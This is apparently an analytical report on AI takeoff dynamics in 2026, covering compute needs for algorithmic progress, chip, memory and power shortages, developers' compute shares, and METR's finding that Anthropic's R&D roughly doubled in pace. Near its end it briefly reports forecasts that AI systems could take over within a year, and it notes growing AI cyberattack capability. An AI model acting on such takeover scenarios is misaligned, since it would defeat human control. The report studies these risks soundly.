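*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates, from the original papers, how much compute was used in the experiments behind 36 innovations that went into training Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The paper that introduced the Transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no calculation, usually because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of those still needed many chips for a short test.

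Barnett then asked which innovations researchers could still have made with only eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than it took to train GPT-2. About half would have been possible under each limit. He concluded that limits on compute alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

Among experiments that used a significant amount of compute, however, that amount grew about 2.5× a year. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical innovation will take around 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s. The 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP run in the earlier example of a developer with a tenth of the world's chips would use as much compute as about 2,700 such innovations.

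The compute that new ideas need has grown about 2.5× a year, more slowly than the compute used in notable training runs, so new ideas have needed a shrinking fraction of the compute in the largest runs. This is evidence against the view that only near-frontier experiments count. It is weaker evidence that research can do without more chips, because the compute needed has grown about as fast as the chip stock has recently. If the stock grew only 1.3× a year and the compute needed per idea kept growing at 2.5×, the number of projects developers could run would roughly halve every year.

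Compute needs might stop rising if chips were scarce, because researchers would run smaller tests and drop bad ideas sooner. But Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers reported. He left out earlier failures and the later work to show that an idea holds up at scale, which can take much more compute. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that an improvement whose benefits grow with scale may look unimpressive in a small test. A developer short of chips might discover such an idea in a small test and then discard it.

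### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues combine the bottlenecks in a single account of how AI improves itself. In the main loop, the software loop, AI helps to improve its own algorithms. Scarce human labour can weaken this loop if AI lacks the judgement to do some parts of research. A shortage of data can also weaken it, as can a shortage of compute for experiments, training or running the AI researchers (inference). In a slower loop, better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips.

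The main loop sustains an acceleration by itself if

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is the same quantity as r. They took it to be 1, because algorithms had been improving about 3× a year and research inputs had been growing at about the same rate. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Across past models, the score rose 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7), and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ 6.5, meaning that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive.

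Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in software engineering. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% a point. Productivity would have had to rise almost twelvefold to reach the threshold. They concluded that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

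Limits on experiments make the shortfall larger. The fourfold figure covers only the engineers' own work, and research also depends on compute. Cunningham and colleagues also thought the figure was probably too high. If labour has a weight of 60% and σ is 1, fourfold labour makes research about 2.3 times as productive, or 5% more productive per point. A σ below 1 would lower this further.

Two other inputs could reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that algorithms, including the methods used after pretraining, now improve 10× a year. If research inputs still grow 3× a year, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% they measured. The 9% is also an average. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the latest eight points, it would be 17% a point, enough to sustain an acceleration. The engineers' answers also concerned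 a different Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they do not match the 16-point gap exactly. The calculation is useful for showing what to measure, but it is too sensitive to these inputs to rule out that the loop is already close to the threshold.

METR tested this more directly by having AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' time costs roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and the humans' returns fell much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from one run on one task, but it suggests that adding more of today's AI labour brings quickly diminishing returns, perhaps more because the agents have limited ideas than because they lack chips.

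AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose a training process has two steps that each take half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, the whole process would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such cases to produce "growth spurts", in which software improves quickly and then stalls until there is progress on the part that AI can't yet help with.

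The companies could gather better evidence on σ. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on shaky data and assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare the results. Since this would be expensive, they also propose running a cheaper version with AI labour or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

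### What slower chip growth would do to software

The estimates of a software explosion assume a fixed stock of chips. The real stock is growing, which makes progress faster, but steady growth does not make acceleration more likely than the estimates suggest. Chips that grow 2.5× every year add the same amount to the growth rate of effective compute each year, so that rate rises only if software progress accelerates.

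More chips allow more and larger experiments, which lead to more discoveries. This matters most when σ is below 1, because once AI labour is abundant, research can grow only as fast as the compute for experiments. The growth rate of software then settles at r times the growth rate of the chip stock, so even r above 1 gives steady growth instead of an explosion. AI could also help produce more chips, but factories limit the speed of that feedback.

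The table gives the resulting growth of effective compute when σ is below 1 and better software does not make useful experiments cheaper.

| Chip stock grows each year by | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 1.7× | 1.9× |
| 2.5× | 4.7× | 6.3× | 9.9× |

When the calculation left out experiments, effective compute at r = 0.7 grew 2.4× a year in the slow case and 21× in the fast one. At r = 1.5, growth was explosive. With experiments included, chip supply affects the result much more.

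A slowdown in chip production then slows AI progress in two ways, by limiting both the size of training runs and the research that improves software. Suppose r = 1 and growth in the chip stock falls from 2.5× a year to 1.3×. If software kept improving 2.5× a year, effective compute would still grow 3.3× a year. If software slowed along with the chip stock, effective compute would grow only 1.7× a year. A low σ would therefore make takeoff smoother in both respects.

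The slowdown would be harsher if only near-frontier experiments counted. If the largest run grew exactly as fast as the chip stock, the number of such experiments would stay constant. Research speed would then level off while ideas kept getting harder to find, so software progress would fade even as factories kept adding chips. Before that, though, slower growth in the largest runs would help somewhat, because the compute needed for each near-frontier experiment would no longer grow faster than the chip stock.

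The first burst would still happen. At σ ≈ 0.83 and r = 1, software could improve 32× in less than a year after AI took over research, before the ceiling and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slowed progress to the pace of the chip supply. At σ = 0.5, the burst would only double efficiency, a gain that people outside the company might not notice.

A low σ also makes research more sensitive to uneven chip deliveries. Suppose a developer with abundant AI labour doubles its research compute when chips that were waiting for electricity come online. With σ at 1 and equal weights, its research would run about 1.4 times as fast. With σ at 0.5, it would run twice as fast, because a lack of experiments had been limiting its AI researchers.

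## 2026: how much room the leading developers have left

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than chip production and power supply until they can no longer take a larger share of the world's chips. In 2026 they still could, because other firms and other kinds of AI were using most of the world's AI compute. OpenAI and Anthropic were taking over a growing part of it.

### Who was using the chips

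In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute the five best-equipped developers could use at the end of 2025. It counted rented chips as well as owned ones, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. The table compares those figures with the two estimates of how many chips were running then.

| Developer | H100-equivalents (millions) | Share if 16 million were running | Share if 12 million were running |
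|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 | 11% | 14% |
| Anthropic | At least 1 | 6% | 8% |
| xAI | 0.6–0.7 | 4% | 5% |
| Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory together | 1.8–2.4 | 15% | 15% |

OpenAI's figure is the most reliable because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Anthropic's figure is based on an internal OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, and on an Amazon campus in Indiana that held about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The last row is the least certain. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute and Meta about a tenth, but Google allots half of its chips to cloud customers, and both companies also run large recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and adverts each person sees. Epoch AI guessed that each company's AI laboratory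 had roughly half of the company's chips.

By these estimates, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute running in the world, and all five developers together used less than half. Chips that cloud companies use to sell OpenAI's and Anthropic's models might add five percentage points.

The leading developers' share of the world's AI compute was rising. OpenAI's compute had grown about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which Epoch AI took to mean another year of about 4× growth. The world's stock grew 2.6× in the year to November. If both rates hold for all of 2026, the two companies' joint share will rise from about 17% to about 26%.

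### How long the share can keep rising

The time left depends on how far the share can still rise and on how much faster the leaders grow than everyone else:

years left = ln(highest share ÷ present share) ÷ ln(leaders' growth ÷ world's growth)

In an illustration by Epoch AI, two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and grow their compute 4× a year while the world's stock grows 3×, so their share rises by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80% in just under five, which is late 2030 if they start at the end of 2025.

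The result is sensitive to how fast the factories produce chips, so the next table keeps the leaders' growth at 4× and varies the growth of the world's stock. The 2.6× row uses the latest measured rate. The 2.2× row is roughly where growth would settle if AI spending kept rising 70% a year, as the big cloud companies' budgets have, and a dollar bought 30% more computing each year.

| World's stock grows each year by | Two leaders go from 20% to 50% | Two leaders go from 20% to 80% | Five developers go from 40% to 80% |
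|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 2.6× | 2.1 years | 3.2 years | 1.6 years |
| 2.2× | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

When chip production grows more slowly, the leaders run out of room sooner because more of their growth has to come from everyone else's share. In every row, their compute grows 4× a year until the room is gone, so anyone watching only their largest runs would see no sign that chip production had slowed. Their growth would then drop to the world's rate within a short time. The drop is mild in the first row, but in the last row the doubling time of their compute goes from six months to more than ten months.

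For the leaders to keep their old pace after that by paying for more factories, the stock of computing would itself have to grow 4× a year. Over time yearly additions would have to grow 4× too, and since a dollar buys about 30% more computing each year, spending would have to grow 4 ÷ 1.3, or about 3.1×, a year. Epoch AI's more cautious estimate was that spending would have to more than double every year. It expected AI investment of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, almost 1% of world output. At 3.1× a year, that becomes $3 trillion in 2028, nearly $10 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of current world output. Epoch AI thought growth on this scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

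It did not expect a wall, however, since even with flat spending the stock would keep growing for years.

### Whether the leaders can pay for it

The illustration assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to grow their compute 4× a year as long as chips are available. OpenAI's own plans suggest slower growth. *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* figure of about $750 billion for the company's projected spending on compute through 2030. OpenAI's president had testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. If the $750 billion covers the five years from 2026, spending rises about 1.6× a year, and at 30% more computing per dollar each year, OpenAI's compute roughly doubles annually. The world's stock has been growing faster than that, so OpenAI's share would fall. To sustain 4× a year until 2030, OpenAI would have to spend more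 than $6 trillion in total.

Such plans have tended to grow. But OpenAI's revenue also turned out to be smaller than investors had believed. The company told them it was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of September 2026. The widely reported $70 billion had included sales made by its partners, according to Asianet Newsable's *Chip, Cloud Stocks Edge Up Overnight*.

Anthropic has committed itself further ahead. Its October 2026 IPO prospectus describes its compute contracts, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* adds up the named deals to roughly $800 billion, a total that mixes minimums with upper limits. The five largest would cost an average of about $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, so at that quarter's annual rate, these five contracts would cost about 4.6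 times its compute spending and more than twice its revenue. Revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, who called this a slowdown. Four such quarters in a row would still more than quadruple revenue.

So the two companies' share of the world's compute may stop rising for lack of money well before it stops for lack of chips. If investors held them to 30%, the other 70% would remain as slack, and a striking result from either company could persuade investors to fund the use of more of it. A share that levels off for lack of money therefore gives much less assurance of gradual progress than one that levels off because no more compute is available.

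### Memory, parts and permits

In late 2026, the world's supply of running chips was under more strain than the leading developers' share of it. Nvidia's revenue rose 12% from one quarter to the next, from $96.2 billion to $107.6 billion, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. That rate compounds to about 1.6× a year, or about 2× in computing power if chips keep getting 30% cheaper for the same work. One quarter's growth at one supplier is weak evidence, and rivals are growing too. AMD, the next largest seller, expects its revenue to rise more than 80% in 2027. Still, the figure suggests that additions to the world's stock of chips are growing more slowly than the 2.5× a year seen since 2024.

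Memory is one reason. High-bandwidth memory is made of DRAM, which phones and computers also use. Second Thoughts cites an analyst's forecast that AI will take more than half of the world's DRAM capacity in 2026 and 69% in 2027. AI's supply of memory has therefore been growing partly by taking capacity from other products, and little is left to take. From 69%, AI could gain at most another 1.45×, even if nobody bought memory for anything else. After that, its supply grows only as fast as manufacturers add plants. This is only one analyst's forecast, but prices are consistent with it. Altman said in November that computer memory prices had risen five- or sevenfold, according to GamesRadar+'s *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman insists everyone should "be able to buy a lot of RAM"* (2026).

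Suppliers describe the same shortage. Duprey (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Just Delivered a Warning to Investors* that Micron has sold more than 75% of what it expects to ship in its 2027 financial year and cannot tell when supply will catch up. Coherent, which makes the optical parts that carry data between chips, has almost sold out for 2027 and is taking orders for 2028. These shortages add to those in packaging and the most advanced wafers, which were the bottlenecks in 2025 and early 2026.

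Power and construction are the other reason. In October 2026 Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centres would be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, or 34% of what they need (Singh, 2026, in *Explained*). At the efficiency of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025, 32 gigawatts would run about 29 million H100-equivalents, or about 20 million if the estimate includes cooling and other overheads. Both figures are at least as large as all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025, and newer chips would do more computing with the same electricity.

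Several delays have caused the shortfall. According to The Week's *Data centers*, a digest of American press coverage, developers cannot get enough gas turbines, which many of them want for generating power on site, and also face grid limits, too few workers, slow permits and local opposition. In New Mexico, regulators blocked a pipeline that was to supply Oracle's large Jupiter project. Oracle responded with a force majeure notice, which a company uses to limit its liability when events outside its control prevent it from meeting a contract. Google stopped work on two data centres in Finland after a local outcry led to an environmental review.

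In June 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or change their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. New rules could shorten the wait for grid connections in some regions, but they would not increase the supply of turbines or transformers.

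Goldman Sachs estimated that only half of the planned data centre capacity might appear in the near term. Suppose builders plan to triple the stock of running chips in a year, from 1 to 3. If they complete only half of the planned additions, the stock doubles to 2. If factories still delivered all the chips, the number waiting in warehouses would equal the original stock.

### Chips waiting for electricity

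Amazon already has such a stockpile, though its size is unknown. Business Insider obtained internal emails in which the company expected about $5 billion of Nvidia's newest server racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion more every month after that, according to Singh. Some of its data centres lacked the power to run them, and part of the equipment went into storage. Amazon chose to take the racks early through a programme meant to secure scarce hardware.

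Nesov's figures for 2026 training systems imply a cost of about $55,000 per Blackwell chip, including its share of the building. At that price, the $11 billion due by the end of October would buy roughly 200,000 chips, or nearly 500,000 H100-equivalents. If a third of them were in storage, they would match the 160,000 H100-equivalents in the earlier example of a largest training run. Amazon rents compute to both Anthropic and OpenAI, so either might be able to use the stored chips once there was power for them.

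A change in the usual delay between a chip's sale and its use has the same effect on a larger scale. If the whole industry had cut that delay from two quarters to one, the stock of chips in use at the end of 2025 would have been a third larger with no increase in production. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time from about three months to a few weeks during 2025. Power shortages lengthen the delay again, so more chips accumulate for later use.

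The release would probably come site by site, as separate substations and gas plants start up, so the world's compute would rise fairly smoothly. A single developer's compute might rise less smoothly than factory output alone would suggest, but the jumps would be small. If one large site with a tenth of its chips came online all at once, the developer would gain nearly a month's worth of growth (at 4× a year, compute grows 12% a month).

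### Orders that chip makers may have counted twice

At an event held by the news outlet Semafor on 16 November 2026, Altman questioned how much of the apparent demand for chips was real. Many companies now make AI chips, he said, and many of them expect to sell most of their output to OpenAI and Anthropic, so they negotiate with their own suppliers "assuming that we're going to buy all of their chips", as Duprey quoted him. He added that OpenAI's demand and data centres are limited. In a longer version of the remarks, reported in Chinese in 格隆汇's *奥特曼：芯片厂商在高估OpenAI需求* (2026), he explained that there had long been essentially one supplier, so whoever was adding up the need for wafers could ask a company like OpenAI what it expected to buy.

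An invented example shows how the error grows. Suppose OpenAI needs 12 gigawatts of chips, and three chip makers each plan to sell it 8. Together they reserve wafers and memory for 24 gigawatts. The wafer and memory manufacturers then see twice the real demand, and so do their own suppliers.

If this has happened widely, some of the shortage will vanish when the chip makers find out, so sold-out order books at Micron and Coherent would be weaker evidence of a lasting limit than they seem. If the chip makers find out after the chips are made, prices fall, and a developer with power and cash can expand quickly. If they find out earlier, manufacturers cancel expansions, and supply grows more slowly for several years.

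Altman has an interest in the matter, since a buyer gains when suppliers compete for its orders. Suppliers have the opposite interest, and AMD's chief executive maintained that demand exceeded supply. Rental prices are better evidence than either side's statements because they reflect chips in use rather than on order. They had risen about 30% by May 2026, and according to Second Thoughts, rents for four-year-old H100s, which had been falling as the chips aged, had begun to climb steeply. The shortage was therefore real in the spring, even if orders had weakened by November. Altman said that demand for data centres remained solid and that he was worried about the timing.

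### A data centre changes hands

Developers can also get more compute by taking over what another company already runs. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built for its own models, and part of the larger Colossus 2. Colossus 1 held about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quoted the terms from the prospectus of SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The capacity would arrive during May and June 2026, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice.

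Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the site increased its compute by up to 30% within about two months. At a growth rate of 3× to 4× a year, adding that much without the purchase would have taken about as long, so the purchase roughly doubled Anthropic's pace for that period. xAI gave up nearly half of the compute it was running at the start of 2026, and the world's total stock did not change.

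By October the arrangement had grown to be worth up to $120.5 billion, and Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered the full capacity in December, Tom's Hardware reports. At the first agreement's price per chip, that monthly payment would rent at least 740,000 H100-equivalents, more than xAI had in total at the end of 2025. The price may well have changed since the first agreement.

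xAI could spare the chips because its models had few users. Second Thoughts goes so far as to call it an unimportant player that cannot make use of Colossus 1. Anthropic, in contrast, had more customers than it could serve. In its prospectus it described itself as operating in a "compute-constrained environment", and its revenue for each dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company that earns this much from a chip can outbid one that earns little. As long as such differences persist, compute will keep moving toward the leaders, and a shortage speeds this up by raising the price that the weaker firm can get.

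Some of the compute that the leading developers don't control would be harder to acquire. Meta has said that AI recommendations drove much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos, so moving the chips behind those recommendations to its AI lab would cost it advertising income. Other chips serve firms that signed contracts for them years ahead, and Epoch AI warns that buying out those contracts might be difficult and expensive.

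The next table gives the largest gain each move could have brought at the end of 2025, and how long a developer growing 4× a year would need to achieve the same gain.

| Move | Gain in compute | Equivalent growth at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic takes over Colossus 1 | Up to 1.3× for Anthropic | 2 months |
| OpenAI and Anthropic pool their chips | 1.6× for OpenAI, up to 2.7× for Anthropic | 4 months, up to 9 months |
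| Meta gives all its recommender chips to its AI laboratory | About 2× for the laboratory | 6 months |
| All five developers pool their chips | 3× to 3.4× for OpenAI | About 10 months |
| OpenAI gets every AI chip running in the world | 7× to 9× | 17 to 19 months |

Even the last and quite unrealistic case is worth less than two years of OpenAI's actual growth, and less than the tenfold efficiency gain that a single very good algorithm might bring. Mergers and rented sites can produce visible jumps for one company, and a government that combined several developers could produce a larger one, but these moves would not by themselves turn a slow takeoff into a sudden one. They could matter more in combination with other changes. A developer that tripled its chips by merging, and also gave a larger share of them to one run, could make that run far more than three times as large.

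### Overhang or crunch

Second Thoughts expects the spare chip-making capacity that fed AI's growth to run down over the next few years, and describes the present as a crunch in which people with money get the best models and others make do. But Epoch AI thinks the leading developers still have room to grow that could last until about 2030.

The two accounts concern different shares, one inside the other:

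leaders' compute = compute the chip industry could supply × AI's share of that × leaders' share of AI compute

Second Thoughts covers the second term, AI's share of chip production, and Epoch AI covers the third, the leaders' share of AI compute. AI's share of memory has passed half by the analyst's forecast, and the essay reports a common expectation that AI will use most of the world's advanced chip-making capacity by 2030. The leaders' share of AI compute is still around a quarter, so the two accounts can both be right. Together they imply, though neither states it, that growth in the world's stock of AI compute will slow as AI's share of the chip industry approaches its limit, and that the leaders will then use up their own room faster if they keep to their pace. That moves the likely date when they run out of room from the top row of the earlier table towards the lower ones, from late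 2030 to 2028 or 2029.

In a shortage, customers see similar price rises and tighter quotas whether or not the leading developers have room left to grow. The price rises of 2026 came partly from the leaders' own efforts to take a larger share, so they do not show that the leaders had reached a limit. Epoch AI suspected that buying by OpenAI and Anthropic was the main cause. Second Thoughts expects the shortage to slow progress in AI's abilities without stopping it, because companies are building new factories and better algorithms keep getting more out of each chip.

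How suddenly a leader could use its remaining room depends on contracts as much as on chips. Much of the growth is visible long in advance. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun on 30 June 2026. According to IBTimes UK, Reuters found that about 80% of the $518 billion or more that Anthropic expected to spend over a decade was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. Commitments like these tie up chips for years, so a rival with a sudden breakthrough could not take them. Other contracts are more flexible. Anthropic can leave its agreement with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Compute held on such terms could move to another developer within a few months, about as fast as developers can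 prepare a very large training run to use it.

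## 2026: measured AI speed-ups and halted training runs

AI chips were scarce and expensive in 2026, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute was still on course to grow about fourfold, so the year isn't a test of what happens when the leaders' compute grows only as fast as factories allow. The evidence from 2026 does include measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research, and several weeks when developers stopped some training runs while chips kept arriving.

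### Public measures of capability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about as fast in 2026 as in the two years before. It was 150 in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). That is a rise of about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 since September 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but the public record shows no second acceleration.

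METR's time horizons are less useful. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months. A model's horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. By May 2026 METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers longer measurements unreliable with its present tasks. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up in the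 second half of the year.

Progress was faster in some areas. The UK AI Security Institute found in May that AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks was growing faster than the earlier trend. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk in cybersecurity in February, as a precaution, and rated Astra "Critical", the next level up, in September. AI also advanced very quickly in mathematics. The futurist Ramez Naam explains in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that these fields move first because computers can generate endless training problems and check the answers without waiting for people or the physical world. Much of AI research, by contrast, has to wait for experiments.

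Revenue also seemed to accelerate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024, 4.7× in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8× in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3× to 4× a year and Anthropic 10×, so the total grew faster largely because Anthropic made up more of it. By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had fallen well below its earlier pace.

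### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from Anthropic. METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3× or 3×.

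The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including every developer's models gives 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

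This is hard to reconcile with the steady public trend. If the best public score had begun rising 1.9 times as fast in October 2025, it would have reached nearly 180 by September 2026, compared with Astra's 167. Part of the explanation is that METR could see models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these finished training in July, August to September, and September to October. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 documentation had put the acceleration at 1.7×, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace.

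Anthropic's starting point may also explain some of the gap. METR considered that the company's earlier scores might understate its models' abilities. If a company starts behind its rivals and then catches up, its own scores will accelerate sharply even if the best score in the field rises steadily. The 1.4× figure is therefore a better guide to progress across the whole field, and the 1.9× figure is a better guide to progress inside Anthropic.

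METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Suppose half of Anthropic's earlier progress came from software and half from compute, as Davidson and Houlden assumed for AI in general. If the total pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and compute's contribution stayed at 0.5, software's contribution rose from 0.5 to 1.4, which would make software progress 2.8 times as fast as before. But developers also use compute for experiments, and Anthropic's total compute grew very quickly. Its researchers could probably run many more experiments, which could account for some of the gain.

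METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. The finding is compatible with Anthropic's description of itself as short of compute, because a company can have too few chips for its customers while the number available to its researchers keeps growing.

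Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removals in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that details of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis. METR warned that its figure could be too high, because the index favours tasks that are easy to verify and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure could also be too low if AI is now taking over more research tasks.

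### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress doubled from 1 to 2, it would have reached only 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That could explain why Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning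 threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic's own models rated Claude as having "led" less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Naam points out that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none autonomously. Researchers also told METR that AI helped mainly as an assistant, though they described early signs of autonomous contributions.

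OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Naam found in OpenAI's own records that its models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They maintained an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average for the first seven months of the year. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR had estimated an 80% success rate on coding tasks that take people three hours, so tests may greatly exaggerate what AI can do unaided in a research laboratory. The flat average could hide some progress if researchers gave better models harder tasks.

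Naam concluded that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also found the loop too weak, but by a factor of less than two. According to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, Naam saw no sign in September that AI progress was speeding up. METR's report has since weakened that point, at least for Anthropic. But a single rise in pace, even a doubling, is not an explosion, and one year of data, with a break in October 2025, is too little to show that the pace will keep rising.

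Measurements of individual productivity vary even more. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and AI made them 19% slower. When METR (2026) repeated the trial with some of the same people, AI seemed to make them 18% faster, and new recruits 4% faster, though both results were also consistent with no effect. The true gain may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tend to drop out of such trials. METR (2026) also asked technical workers how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated 1.3× for March 2025 and 2× for March 2026, with METR's own staff giving the lowest estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated about 12× for its newest internal model, but METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

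Anthropic's count of merged code is firmer but harder to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, argued that if coding took half of an engineer's time and the rest of the work had to grow in step with the code, even instant coding could only double output. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now produce more code relative to their other work. Either they use code to replace some of that work, or they write a lot of code that they would previously have thought not worth writing. Code that replaces other work would speed up research much more than extra code of little value.

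### Forecasts for 2027

According to thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*, the many forecasters who shortened their timelines after METR's report include the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants developers to pause. The blogger puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50% and presents this as a disagreement with the AI Futures Project, so the group apparently puts it at 50% or higher.

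These dates come before the forecast slowdown in compute, which on present trends won't constrain the leading developers before 2028. If the forecasts are right, takeoff would begin while compute was still growing fast. Slower chip production would matter mainly if the forecasts are wrong by a year or more.

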